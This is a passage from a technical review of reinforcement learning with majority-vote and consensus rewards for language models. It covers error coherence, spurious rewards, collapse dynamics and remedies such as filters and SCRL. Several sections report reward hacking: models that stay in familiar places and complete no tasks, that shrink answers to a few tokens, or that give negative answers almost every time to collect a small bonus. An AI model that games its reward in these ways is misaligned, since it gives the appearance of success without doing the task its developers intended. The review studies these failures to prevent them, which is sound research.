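Confidence rewards and the learned reward model came close to gold but fell measurably short. The gap was larger for confidence rewards on the two Llama models, where INTUITOR scored only 0.76 and 0.79 even after the adjustment for length.

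Wilson and colleagues conclude that error structure matters, not error rate. The length-rule comparison supports the claim about structure well, but dismissing the error rate is too strong, because the damage from the length rule grew steadily with it. Majority voting also had a low error rate on these rollouts, so the comparison does not show how voting would perform with many more wrong rewards.

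Coherence alone doesn't predict the damage either. The learned reward model's errors had a coherence of 0.054, higher than the 0.043 for the length rule at 20%, yet its update stayed close to the gold update. This can happen when the shared error is small compared with the gold signal or points partly in the same direction.

*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) tested a related idea by training a tiny network on 64 single-digit multiplication questions. The checker accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer for every question. The researchers varied how many questions shared the same wrong answer without changing the number of mistakes in the checker.

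Before training, about 13% of the network's accepted answers were wrong. When each wrong answer was accepted on only one question, training reduced the share to 2.5%, because training on the other 63 questions penalised that answer. When the same wrong answer was accepted on every question, the share after training averaged 16%, with large differences between runs. The contrast was much clearer under GRPO, where the share fell by 10 points in the first case and rose by 66 in the second. Giving each question its own copy of the network removed the effect, which is good evidence that shared parameters caused it.

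Majority voting could make a shared mistake more dangerous than it was in this experiment. Li and colleagues used a fixed checker, so a wrong answer could not gain acceptance on new questions. With a consensus reward, a wrong answer that spreads to more questions can become the majority answer on those questions and be rewarded there too.

### From single updates to whole training runs

Similar updates did not produce equally good models. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base twice on the same sequence of questions, once with each reward. On MATH-500, maj@64 rose from 0.747 to 0.772 after 20 steps with votes and to 0.845 with gold. Single-answer accuracy rose by 23.7 points with votes and 26.2 with gold. Voting produced about 90% of gold's gain in single-answer accuracy but only about a quarter of its gain in maj@64.

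Doubling the batch from 256 to 512 questions did not clearly help. After ten steps, maj@64 on the hardest problems was 0.545, compared with 0.582 for gold, a difference within sampling error. The researchers had expected little improvement because 256 questions should already be enough for incoherent errors to cancel.

Errors from different steps might add up instead. Between steps 3 and 11, the average cosine between errors from two different steps was 0.030, compared with 0.001 for a random reward and 0.400 for gold gradients. The size of the summed errors grew as the number of steps to the power 0.594. When the signs of the same errors were randomly reversed, the power was 0.540, so the errors accumulated slightly faster than a random walk.

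If an alignment of 0.030 persisted, the shared part of the errors would outweigh the random part after about 33 steps, but it would still be small next to the gold signal. The per-step errors were 24% to 64% as large as the gold update, so by the same formula the total error in a long run would be roughly 7% to 17% of the total gold signal. This drift could cause a collapse only if the shared error grew stronger or the gold signal grew weaker later in training.

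The study could not observe either, because collapse usually takes hundreds of steps, while its runs lasted only 26 and its analysis stops at step 20. The entropy of the model trained on votes rose sharply after step 15, and Wilson and colleagues did not investigate why. They also trained only one model, so the five-model result covers only the direction of an update and not the outcome of training.

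A good starting direction is not enough to predict success. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct had a corrected cosine of 0.997 before training, but Rahman and colleagues found that it got worse at mathematics when they trained it on consensus rewards.

### Models that improve under almost any reward

Another explanation for the early gains is that some models improve even when the reward contains no information about correctness. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 300 steps with five different rewards and measured the gain on MATH-500.

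| Reward | Gain in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Gold | 29.1 |
| Match with the starting model's majority answer | 27.1 |
| Match with a majority answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| Random, with a 50% chance of 1 | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested format | 13.8 |

For the third reward, the researchers kept only questions with a wrong majority answer and rewarded the model for repeating that answer. The model gained 24.1 points, which fits the claim that wrong labels often do little harm. So, at least for this model, a large gain under majority voting is weak evidence that the votes provided much information about correctness.

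Most of these gains did not carry over to other model families. Llama and OLMo models usually showed little change or got worse under the random and incorrect rewards. On AIME 2025, whose problems were too recent to be in any of the models' training data, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained clearly more from the gold reward than from the others.

Shao and colleagues suggest that training brought out the model's existing habit of writing Python code as part of its reasoning, without running it. Code appeared in 65% of its solutions before training and in around 90% or more after training on the flawed rewards. Solutions with code were more accurate. When the researchers rewarded the model simply for including the word "python", its accuracy rose as well.

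It is still unclear why a random reward would strengthen this habit. The abstract of the 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* attributes the effect to clipping, which can favour behaviour that is already probable. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes that explanation. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) points to contamination, meaning the model had already seen the test problems. On newly generated calculations, the same Qwen model improved steadily only with correct rewards. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also argues that spurious rewards activate memorised answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, leaves the question open because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings.

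The gains may also look larger than they are. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a trained model should at least beat what the starting model can do with better prompting. Graphcore Research's summary of *Spurious Rewards* reports a baseline of 49.4%, but critics put it at 64.3%. With the higher baseline, the gain from random rewards would shrink from 21.4 points to 6.5, and the gain from gold rewards from 29.1 to 14.2.

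Contamination cannot explain every case. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained successive versions of OLMo-2-7B on newly generated arithmetic problems. The version from the end of general pretraining gained an average of 79.5 points from gold rewards but only 4.3 from random ones. The version trained on another 5 billion tokens of more specialised text gained an average of 26.8 points from random rewards.

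That average combines very different results. Four of the eight runs produced most of the gain, and across 12 versions from the specialised stage, the average effect of random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points. Still, Mao and colleagues found that the later version also gained more when both versions trained on the same rollouts with the same random rewards, so the starting model must account for part of the effect.

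This work weakens the evidence from Wilson and colleagues' training runs, all of which used a Qwen model, but it explains their gradient measurements much less well. The gradient from a random reward had no consistent direction, while the gradient from the consensus reward had the same direction as the one from gold. Clipping cannot explain this result either, because they measured the gradients before clipping had any effect.

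Some of the agreement between the consensus and gold updates may still come from habits that have little to do with choosing the right answer. At the first step, about a third of Qwen3-4B-Base's rollouts had no readable final answer, and both rewards gave these zero. Adding back the questions with no correct rollouts also increased the consensus update's component along the gold direction, from about 1.06 to 1.44 times the gold update's length. A vote among wrong answers can hardly identify the right one, so the shared direction probably includes general improvements such as finishing the solution and stating an answer.

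### How a small shared error could grow into a collapse

Shared parameters can spread both good and bad habits between questions. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) uses this to explain why collapse mainly affects large training sets.

In Ding's model, each of N questions has two possible answers, + and −. The model answers + with probability p, and z = ln(p/(1 − p)) is the corresponding logit. With three votes per question, the average push from the consensus reward is

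F(z) = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

This is positive when + is the more likely answer and negative when − is. Each question has its own parameter, but all questions also share one parameter that shifts their logits in the same direction. The strength of this coupling is λ. With a learning rate η, the logit of question i changes at the rate

dz_i/dt = (η/N) · F(z_i) + ηλ² · average(F)

The first term makes the model more confident in its current answer to that question. It gets weaker as N grows because each question comes up less often in training. The second term adds up the effects of training on all questions, so it does not shrink.

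If half the questions lean towards + and half towards −, the average push is zero. Random sampling will eventually shift all of them slightly, say towards +. Questions leaning towards + then push harder towards +, and those leaning towards − push back less, so the shift grows as long as most answer probabilities are between about 21% and 79%. Once most are outside that range, the shift fades.

The outcome depends on whether the individual answers settle before the shared shift takes over. The critical number of questions is approximately

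N_c = ln(1/δ) / (λ² · ln[F\*/F(a)])

where δ is the size of the initial random shift, a is the starting logit and F\* is the largest value of F, about 0.096. Doubling the coupling cuts the critical number to about a quarter. In simulations with λ = 0.1 and a starting probability of 62%, the transition came at about 536 questions. In runs well above that number, the consensus reward approached 1 and accuracy fell from 80% to 50%, because every question ended up with the same answer.

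The experiments by He and colleagues show a similar-looking transition between 128 and 512 questions. This does not count as a successful numerical prediction, because Ding chose λ for the simulation and no one has measured it in a language model.

Ding also tested the mechanism in a small Transformer that had to decide which of two groups of three digits had the larger sum. One version of the network, built to cancel any shift common to all questions, collapsed in none of 168 runs. When Ding added a strong shared shift back, 335 of 336 runs collapsed. This is direct evidence that coupling between questions can cause constant-answer collapse.

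Predicting whether a particular network would collapse was harder. Forecasts based on measurements taken before training were right in 71% of cases, while always predicting collapse would have been right in 73%. One network that should have been safe collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. A bonus for keeping the two answers balanced stopped the network from giving the same answer to everything, but coupling still reduced accuracy to chance as the network settled on another arbitrary rule.

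Ding's account fits several of the long runs. Collapse can begin during the first pass through a large dataset, because the shared shift does not depend on repeated questions. Easy questions are safer, because the model is already sure of its answers. Fixed labels should also be safer than votes that change with the model. If the labels in Ding's equations never change, a shift towards + lowers the reward on questions labelled −, and training pushes the model back. Votes that change with the model remove this correction.

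Training on fixed labels may also be stable because it moves the model more slowly. Wilson and colleagues found that at step 20, fixed labels from the starting model were nearly as accurate as current votes but produced only 63% of the gold update, compared with 98% for current votes.

The early gradient measurements are compatible with Ding's mechanism. In the simulations, the effective initial shift was only about 0.02 on the logit scale, which changes a probability of 62% by about half a percentage point. A shift that small could leave the first updates almost perfectly aligned with the gold-label updates and still grow large enough to cause a collapse hundreds of steps later.

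Wrong labels probably still contribute to collapse. In *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026), the accuracy of the majority answers declined before test performance fell sharply, and removing the wrong labels kept training stable. But keeping only labels that match the gold answers removes isolated and shared errors together. A better test would track the coherence of the errors through a full collapse in a pretrained language model, using batches of 256 questions or more. If Ding is right, coherence should rise before accuracy falls. If it stays near zero, something other than coherent errors must be causing the collapse.

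## Adding a consensus bonus to a correctness reward

A developer who has an answer key could still add agreement as a small extra reward, hoping to make the model more consistent or to get some signal from questions it never answers correctly. The reward for a rollout is then

R = correct + λ · agree

where "correct" is 1 if the final answer matches the key, "agree" is 1 if it matches the majority answer, and λ is the weight of the bonus. As long as λ is below 1, a correct answer always earns more than a wrong one, since it gets at least 1 and a wrong answer gets at most λ. That makes the design look safe. But GRPO trains on differences within a group, and in a group with no correct rollouts the only differences are the ones the bonus creates.

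### Where the bonus has an effect

Under GRPO, a consensus bonus can change training only on questions where the majority answer is wrong. When the majority is correct, every correct rollout gets 1 + λ and every wrong one gets 0. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the factor 1 + λ, so the advantages are the same as with the gold reward alone. *Learning Spatiotemporal Sensitivity in Video LLMs via Counterfactual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same cancellation for video models, where some methods give an equal bonus to every correct rollout in a group.

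On those questions, the effect of the bonus depends largely on whether any rollout is correct. The table shows two groups of eight rollouts for the price question, whose correct answer is 96, with λ = 0.1.

| Group | Final answer | Rollouts | Advantage with gold reward alone | Advantage with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correct rollout | 100 | 5 | 0 | +0.77 |
| No correct rollout | 80, 104, 120 | 3 | 0 | −1.29 |
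| Two correct rollouts | 96 | 2 | +1.73 | +1.73 |
| Two correct rollouts | 100 | 5 | −0.58 | −0.53 |
| Two correct rollouts | 80 | 1 | −0.58 | −0.78 |

When no rollout gives the correct answer, 96, the gold reward produces no update. With the bonus, five rollouts earn λ and three earn 0. The mean is 0.625λ and the standard deviation is 0.484λ, so each agreeing rollout has an advantage of 0.375λ / 0.484λ = 0.77. λ cancels, so λ = 0.001 gives the same advantages as λ = 0.9. Chen and colleagues derived the same advantages for a reward based on agreement alone. Implementations usually add a small constant such as 10⁻⁶ to the standard deviation, but this matters only if λ is almost as small. A bonus for rare answers would reverse the signs, and its weight would also cancel.

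With two correct rollouts in the group, the weight matters. At λ = 0.1, the bonus barely reduces the penalty on the wrong majority and slightly increases it for the stray answer. At λ = 0.5, the advantages are +1.46 for the correct answer, −0.21 for the wrong majority and −1.88 for the stray.

A correct rollout doesn't guarantee that the wrong majority gets a negative advantage, though. As *CoRPO* (2025) points out, GRPO reinforces a failed rollout whenever its reward exceeds the group average. If c of n rollouts are correct and m give the wrong majority answer, the average is (c + λm)/n, and the wrong majority exceeds it when

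λ > c / (n − m)

With λ = 0.1, this can't happen in a group of eight, but it can in larger groups. Suppose that one of 32 rollouts is correct, six agree on a wrong answer and the other 25 are scattered among other wrong answers. The threshold is then 1/26, or about 0.04. At λ = 0.1, the correct rollout has an advantage of +5.43, each of the six has +0.29, and each of the 25 has −0.29. The wrong majority receives about a quarter of the total positive advantage.

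### How often no rollout is correct

If a model answers a question correctly with probability p, all G rollouts in a group are wrong with probability (1 − p)^G. *Goldilocks RL* (Mahrooghi, Lotfi and Abbe, 2026) treats groups that are all wrong or all correct as wasted computation, because a correctness reward produces no update from them. Its method trains a second network to choose questions that are likely to produce a mixture of right and wrong answers. Adding a consensus bonus produces updates from all-wrong groups, which are common on hard questions.

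| Chance that one rollout is correct | All 8 wrong | All 16 wrong | All 64 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 85% | 53% |
| 5% | 66% | 44% | 4% |
| 10% | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 30% | 6% | 0.3% | about 0% |

When a model gets a question right 5% of the time and each group has eight rollouts, two thirds of the groups contain no correct rollout. If five of the eight rollouts in such a group give the same wrong answer, their advantages add up to 3.9. In the 28% of groups with exactly one correct rollout, that rollout's advantage is only about 2.6. The wrong answer is therefore reinforced more strongly and in more groups. If this makes the correct answer rarer, even more groups will contain no correct rollout.

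This calculation overstates the danger because it treats the question in isolation. Wilson and colleagues found that, before training, the errors of votes on unsolvable questions seemed to cancel across a large batch. A small bonus may do little damage as long as the errors keep cancelling, but the cancellation comes from the batch, not from the bonus's small weight.

### Potential-based shaping

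Reward shaping means adding extra rewards to guide learning. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell described a form of shaping that cannot change which behaviour is best. It gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount on later rewards. For a language model, a state is the question plus the text written so far, and γ is usually 1. When these terms are added up over a whole solution, the potentials of the intermediate states cancel, leaving Φ(finished solution) − Φ(question). If every finished solution has a potential of 0, all solutions to a question have their totals shifted by the same amount, and none gains on another.

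A consensus bonus fails this condition because it adds λ to the reward of finished solutions that give the majority answer and nothing to the rest. Writing it as a potential would require different potentials for different finished solutions, so it would no longer shift them all equally. The theorem also assumes that the potential doesn't depend on the policy, but the majority answer changes as the model changes. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) makes the second objection to a reward for accurate predictions.

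Without the theorem's protection, the bonus can reverse the ranking of two models. A model that always answers correctly still earns the maximum, 1 + λ. But suppose that one model is correct with probability p and scatters its errors so widely that the correct answer always wins the vote, while another always gives the same wrong answer. Their expected rewards are p(1 + λ) and λ, so the model that is never right scores higher if

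p < λ / (1 + λ)

This means any accuracy below 33% for λ = 0.5 and below 9% for λ = 0.1. A small weight thus limits the reversal to hard questions, at least in expected reward. GRPO's division weakens this protection on those questions because they produce the most groups with no correct rollout.

### Other small rewards in groups that all fail

Experiments with other bonuses show how much damage this cancellation can do. Wang trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulator. Completing a task earned 10 points. At each step, the model also predicted features of what it would see next, and earned 0.1 times the change in its prediction accuracy. These changes telescope, so the bonus could add at most 0.1 points per attempt, or 1% of the reward for success.

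However, eleven runs with this bonus and GRPO's usual normalisation collapsed, across different model sizes, weights and group sizes. The 4-billion-parameter model's success rate reached 34% at step 25 but had fallen to zero by step 85. Without the bonus, it finished at about 50%. The collapsed models predicted their surroundings perfectly but completed no tasks, apparently because familiar places are easier to predict and the models stayed in them.

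Wang proves that the weight cancels when every attempt in a group fails, provided the bonus varies much more than the other small terms in the reward. The experimental results are consistent with this. With weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, the largest advantages were all between 7 and 9, and the final success rate was 0% or 1%. These advantages are larger than those in the price example because the program normalised over every step of every attempt, up to 200 values at a time.

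Removing only the division by the standard deviation raised the final success rate from 1% to 51.6%. Keeping the division but discarding groups in which every attempt failed gave 39.6%. A run with neither the division nor the bonus reached 52.6%, so the bonus didn't help even when it was harmless.

Wang also tried a random bonus with the same variance, which the model could not influence. Success fell to 23.4% but did not collapse to zero. Extra variance is therefore harmful in itself, and it seems to be worse when the model can learn to earn the bonus without doing the task. A model can earn a consensus bonus this way by giving the same answer every time.

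Yu (2026), in *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical*, found a similar collapse in mathematics, using a penalty for long answers:

r = correct − λ · min(length/512, 1)

Length is measured in characters here. When every answer in a group is wrong, the shortest one scores best. With λ = 0.3, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 71.5% to 8% within 40 steps, and some runs ended with responses of only a few tokens. With λ lowered to 0.1, accuracy still fell to 5.5%.

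Yu compared several remedies. Many training programs can discard groups whose rollouts all have the same score. The table shows the results when the program checks for identical combined rewards, when it checks for identical correctness scores alone, and when it doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

| Treatment | GSM8K, 1.5-billion-parameter model | MATH, 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
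| Before training | 71.5% | about 52% |
| No filter | 8.0% | 0% |
| Discard groups with equal combined rewards | 4.0% | 0% |
| Discard groups that are all correct or all wrong | 75.4% | 64.7% |
| No filter, no division by the standard deviation | 71.8% | 67.5% |

The results for the first three GSM8K treatments are averages of four runs, and the other trained results are from single runs. A filter on the combined reward fails because the length penalty gives different scores to the wrong answers, so the group's scores are no longer uniform. Yu repeated this comparison in an unmodified trainer that replaces discarded groups with new questions. Filtering on correctness led to 76.3% accuracy, while filtering on the combined reward led to 16.0% with no warning from the trainer.

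A filter on correctness would also make a consensus bonus much safer, even with an imperfect answer key. Accuracy still finished at about 75% when Yu reversed roughly 5% or 15% of the correctness labels. But with the filter, the bonus would have very little effect. The bonus would apply only in groups that contain some correct answers and a wrong majority, where it would mainly soften the penalty on that majority.

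The type of bonus matters too. In single runs, Yu found no collapse when wrong answers were rewarded for being longer or for following the requested format. A short response can leave out the answer, while a padded or well-formatted one still contains it. A consensus bonus also requires a complete answer, so it may be closer to the format bonus at first. It would become more like the length penalty if the model learned to produce matching answers without working through the problem.

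### Lowering the weight or requiring a correct answer

An auxiliary reward that depends only on the final answer is a closer comparison. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) rewarded mathematics answers for being negative numbers, although only about 5% of the correct answers were negative. In a separate test, they rewarded responses shorter than 200 tokens. The table gives pass@4, the chance that at least one of four samples is correct.

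| Reward | Qwen3-1.7B, negative | Qwen3-1.7B, brief | Qwen3-4B, negative | Qwen3-4B, brief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 14.0% | 14.0% | 7.6% | 7.6% |
| Correctness only | 48.1% | 48.1% | 63.4% | 63.4% |
| 0.9 correctness + 0.1 auxiliary | 4.0% | 20.2% | 61.6% | 21.3% |
| Equal weights | 2.6% | 13.8% | 4.1% | 22.0% |
| Equal weights, no division by the standard deviation | 3.6% | 17.4% | 3.9% | 21.2% |
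| Auxiliary reward only for correct answers | 49.4% | 45.3% | 63.2% | 58.1% |

The 0.9 and 0.1 weights correspond to λ = 0.11, so a correct answer earned far more reward than a negative one. Even so, Qwen3-1.7B ended up giving negative answers 99.9% of the time. Smaller auxiliary weights delayed the collapse, but every weight from 0.1 to 0.5 eventually produced nearly 100% negative answers.

Li and colleagues give the same explanation as the worked example. When no rollout in a group is correct, the rewards have only two values and normalisation cancels the weight, so no fixed weight is safe for a training set that includes hard questions. This doesn't fully explain why Qwen3-4B avoided collapse on negative answers at the same weight. It was less accurate than Qwen3-1.7B before training, so it presumably began with at least as many all-wrong groups. It may have learned to solve the problems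 before it learned the shortcut.

Removing the division by the standard deviation did not help here, although it had worked for both Wang and Yu. The weight probably explains the difference. Without the division, a small weight stays small, but Li and colleagues tested only equal weights, which make a negative wrong answer worth as much as a correct positive one. So their results don't show how a small auxiliary reward would behave without the division.

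Their own solution is to pay the auxiliary reward only for correct answers:

R = correct × (1 + λ · auxiliary) / (1 + λ)

All wrong answers then earn 0. This kept accuracy close to that of correctness-only training and, in the brevity test, made Qwen3-4B's responses 44% shorter.

Giving a consensus bonus only to correct rollouts would keep it from rewarding wrong answers, but it would have no effect on training. Correct rollouts all give the same answer, so either all of them match the majority or none do. They therefore earn equal rewards, and GRPO computes the same advantages as it would from the gold reward alone. A brevity bonus can still distinguish between correct rollouts, because one correct solution can be shorter than another.

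So a plain vote bonus can't improve on a gold reward by telling good correct solutions from bad ones. It changes GRPO's advantages only when the majority is wrong, and adding the gate removes even that change. Any benefit would have to be indirect, for example if rewarding popular wrong answers taught the model to finish its solutions.

### Direct tests with an agreement term

Tests that add a consensus bonus to a correctness reward are rare. The result of such a test would depend on how many different answers a question allows.

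If all rollouts are wrong on a yes/no question, such as those Jiang and Zhai asked about the order of named people, they have all given the same answer. A bonus that depends only on the answer is then equal for all of them and cancels out. The harmful case in the price example, where some wrong rollouts agree and others don't, requires at least two different wrong answers.

There is, however, a test of a related consistency reward. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-Thought Reinforcement Learning for Multi-modal Large Language Models*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that accepts images and video, on multiple-choice questions. Their method, ACRE, compares two answers based on the same reasoning:

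1. The model writes its reasoning and chooses an answer.
2. The program shuffles the answer options.
3. The model receives its original reasoning with the shuffled options and chooses again.
4. The program adds a bonus of 1 if both answers are correct, 0.9 if exactly one is correct, and 0.3 if both are wrong but agree. Two different wrong answers earn no bonus.

This is added to the usual reward for a correct first answer. Unlike a vote, the check can distinguish two correct rollouts, because one solution may lead to the right choice after shuffling while another does not.

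Huang and colleagues varied the bonus for agreeing on a wrong answer and measured accuracy on MMVU, a set of questions about videos.

| Bonus when both answers are wrong but agree | Accuracy on MMVU |
|---|---|
| 0 | 64.3% |
| 0.3 | 65.6% |
| 0.5 | 62.9% |

Ordinary GRPO reached 60.8%, so ACRE kept most of its gain over it when agreement between wrong answers was not rewarded. Huang and colleagues suggest that a moderate bonus stabilises learning by encouraging reasoning that leads to a consistent answer, while the other rewards steer the model towards correct answers.

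The evidence for this is thin. The paper reports one score per setting, and lowering the bonus for one correct answer from 0.9 to 0.8 also changed accuracy by about two points. The best values seem to have been chosen on the same benchmark used in the main comparison, which could make the gain look larger than it is.

The way GRPO computes advantages also makes the difference between 0.3 and 0.5 harder to interpret. If every rollout in a group is wrong both times and nothing else in the reward varies, the two bonuses produce identical advantages. Any real difference must come from groups with at least one correct answer, where the larger bonus narrows the gap between consistent wrong answers and better ones. Raising the bonus from 0 to 0.3 produces updates in groups that previously had none, which didn't cause an obvious collapse in this experiment.

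### A small bonus on top of the vote

The cancellation of λ also affects methods in which agreement is the main reward and something else is the bonus. In the majority-gated reward of Gwak and Ritter, a rollout that matches the majority answer gets

R = 2g − 1 + λ · clip(q − mean(q), −δ, δ)

with g = 1, λ = 0.1 and δ = 0.5. Rollouts that don't match get −1. The score q ranks the reasoning, and mean(q) is its average over the agreeing rollouts. One version, self-certainty, is higher when the model's token probabilities are further from uniform. The other, UID-Conj, favours solutions in which uncertainty varies over the whole text but changes smoothly from one part to the next.

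The bonus applies only if at least two rollouts agree. The clip acts on the reward, whereas GRPO clips the importance ratio to limit repeated updates. Clipping the reward preserves the order of the rewards but does not keep the advantages small.

Suppose all eight rollouts agree, and the bonus raises four of the rewards to 1.02 and lowers the other four to 0.98. The standard deviation is 0.02, so the advantages are +1 and −1. If only five of the eight agree, most of the standard deviation comes from the gap between 1 and −1, and with the same differences of 0.02, the agreeing rollouts' advantages range only from about 0.75 to 0.80.

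Gwak and Ritter's own derivation shows that their bonus causes updates in unanimous groups, where ordinary TTRL makes none. When the unanimous answer is wrong, the model keeps learning to prefer some wrong solutions over others.

They tested the method by training Qwen3-1.7B for two passes through the 30 problems of AIME 2026, without using the answers. They then measured accuracy on those problems and on HMMT 2026, MinervaMath and the Diamond subset of GPQA. The size of the improvement from UID-Conj depends on the comparison.

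| Comparison | Gain in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| With TTRL, all four sets | 2.08 | not reported |
| With the starting model, all four sets | 1.68 | not reported |
| With TTRL, without the training problems | 1.22 | −0.25 to 2.85 |
| With TTRL, without the training problems, weighting every question equally | 0.95 | −0.32 to 2.27 |
| With a random bonus, without the training problems | 1.23 | −0.06 to 2.54 |

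The 2.08-point gain in the abstract includes the 30 problems used for training. On those problems, accuracy was 30.7% with TTRL and 35.3% with UID-Conj, a difference of seven correct answers in 150 samples. The reported intervals for the other three sets all include zero, and they don't account for differences between training runs. Ordinary TTRL made the model slightly worse on those three sets, so UID-Conj's gain over the starting model was only about half a point there.

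To test whether the score itself mattered, Gwak and Ritter calculated the UID-Conj bonuses as usual and then shuffled them among the agreeing rollouts in each group. Shuffling keeps the spread of the rewards but breaks their link to the reasoning. On the three mathematics and science sets for which they report this control, average accuracy was 31.6% with TTRL, 33.5% with shuffled bonuses and 33.8% with the real ones. Shuffled bonuses therefore produced most of the gain.

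Independent random scores also create extra updates in unanimous groups, but they reached only 32.0% on the same three sets, so those updates alone may not explain the improvement. Chance could explain much of the difference between the versions. On the larger Qwen3-4B, UID-Conj and ordinary TTRL had the same average accuracy over the four sets, 39.6%.

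## Controlled tests of weights, penalties and exploration bonuses

A developer without an answer key can keep the vote as the main signal but adjust its influence on training. Some methods weaken the reward when few rollouts agree, some limit how far training moves the model, and others reward varied answers. Several of these methods slow or prevent the drift towards a single answer, but vote counts alone can't establish whether that answer is correct.

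### Rewarding only clear majorities

GRPO pushes each supporter of the majority answer harder when the majority is small. Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *What If Consensus Lies?*, argue that this does the most damage on hard questions, where small majorities are common and often wrong. Their method, Selective-Complementary Reinforcement Learning (SCRL), therefore labels answers more cautiously:

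- **Positive label.** The most frequent answer gets one only if it has at least 37.5% of the votes and leads the runner-up by more than 12.5 percentage points.
- **Negative label.** An answer gets one if it has less than 12.5% of the votes and its solutions have at least average entropy.

The reward for a rollout with answer a is

R = p(a) · [a is positive] + (p(a) − 0.125) · [a is negative] − 0.1 · (H(a) − H̄)

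Each bracket equals 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise. Here p(a) is the share of votes for answer a, H(a) is the average entropy of the solutions that end in a, and H̄ is the average entropy of all solutions to the question.

In the price example, the wrong answer, 100, has exactly 37.5% of the votes but leads the correct answer, 96, by only 12.5 points, so it narrowly misses a positive label. The three stray answers have 12.5% each and narrowly avoid negative labels. Only the entropy term remains. Its weight of 0.1 cancels under GRPO, so the model trains at full strength on whichever answers it gave most confidently.

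Negative labels can also help a wrong leading answer. Suppose a group of 32 rollouts has no positive labels. Ten rollouts have negative labels and get a reward of about −0.1 each, while the other 22 get 0. Ignoring the entropy term, each of the 22 has an advantage of +0.67, so the leading answer gains probability, along with every other answer without a negative label.

Yan and colleagues compared SCRL with TTRL using 32 votes per question and 16 rollouts per update. The table gives pass@1.

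| Test set | Qwen2.5-3B, TTRL | Qwen2.5-3B, SCRL | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, TTRL | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, SCRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 2.6% | 8.4% | 16.8% | 26.9% |
| AMC | 39.4% | 41.5% | 65.7% | 66.9% |
| MATH-500 | 66.9% | 68.2% | 85.7% | 85.6% |
| Minerva | 31.6% | 29.5% | 14.5% | 41.6% |
| GPQA | 25.0% | 25.7% | 25.5% | 25.4% |
| Average | 33.1% | 34.7% | 41.6% | 49.3% |

About 70% of the larger model's average gain comes from Minerva, a set of science problems on which TTRL broke down during training. The 14.5% is TTRL's best score before its accuracy fell. SCRL prevented that breakdown, which is probably its most useful result. The gain on AIME 2025 is also large in percentage points, but the set has only 30 problems, so the larger model solved about three more and the smaller one about two more.

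SCRL did worse than TTRL on Minerva with the smaller model. Yan and colleagues suggest that the model's answers were too scattered to pass the thresholds, partly because differences in rounding or notation split the votes for the correct answer. Doubling the number of votes didn't help, as SCRL still scored 29.5% and TTRL scored 33.5%.

The negative labels seem to matter most. Without them, Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 8.4% to 1.2%, below the 1.9% it had before training. This may be because groups without a positive label then train on the entropy term alone. Giving negative labels to all rare answers, regardless of entropy, reduced accuracy to 3.6%.

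Yan and colleagues report that the negative labels were almost always right on AMC. This is unsurprising, because at most one of the many rare answers to a question can be correct. They also found lower average entropy in correct solutions than in wrong ones, for example 0.208 against 0.288 on AIME 2024. But those averages cover a whole test set, and correct solutions come disproportionately from easy questions. The gap may therefore be much smaller between correct and wrong solutions to the same question, which is the comparison the method relies on.

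SCRL also preserved more alternative answers than TTRL. After Qwen2.5-3B was trained on AIME 2025, its pass@16 on AMC was 60.2% with SCRL and 54.2% with TTRL. Both were below the starting model's 67.5%.

### Smaller updates when the vote is close

Wang and colleagues distinguish bad luck in sampling from a wrong underlying preference. They built Prompt-Conditional Distributionally Robust DPO (PC-Dr.DPO) to limit the damage from bad luck. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of solutions, making the winner more probable relative to the loser. In PC-Dr.DPO, the winner ends in the pseudo-label and the loser ends in some other answer.

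For each pair i, let ν_i be the model's current preference for the winner, on a scale from 0 to 1, measured relative to the model that wrote the solutions. PC-Dr.DPO weights the pairs for a question in proportion to

ν_i^(1/β), with β = 2κ

where κ is the share of votes for the majority answer. A small κ shifts weight towards pairs on which the model already prefers the winner. Those pairs need little further change, so the limit on the size of the update falls.

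The reweighting has a mild effect. For two pairs with preferences of 0.6 and 0.4, a nearly unanimous vote gives weights of about 55% and 45%. A vote share of 25% gives 69% and 31%, which lowers the limit on the update by about 6%. Immediately after sampling, the model is still identical to the one that wrote the solutions, so every ν_i is 0.5 and all pairs have equal weight whatever the vote. The reweighting can therefore only affect later updates from the same rollouts.

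PC-Dr.DPO has two other parts. After the first step, it chooses the pseudo-label by adding up how much the last update raised the log-probability of each answer's solutions, instead of counting votes. It also stores a question's solutions the first time they all agree, and trains on those solutions if a later pseudo-label differs from their answer. This protects unanimous answers from being forgotten, whether they are correct or wrong.

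Wang and colleagues tested five models on six sets of questions and found that PC-Dr.DPO matched or beat the strongest of three baselines in 24 of 30 settings. The 24 were 18 wins, four ties and two settings on AIME 2025 in which PC-Dr.DPO and every baseline collapsed. Wang and colleagues compared the models at the end of training rather than at their best point, which better reflects the results a developer would get without knowing when to stop.

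Many of the wins are small, such as 78.2% against 77.9% on MATH-500 for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct. The clearest improvement is on the mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, where TTRL reduced Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's accuracy from 53.6% to 46.0%, while PC-Dr.DPO raised it to 64.7%.

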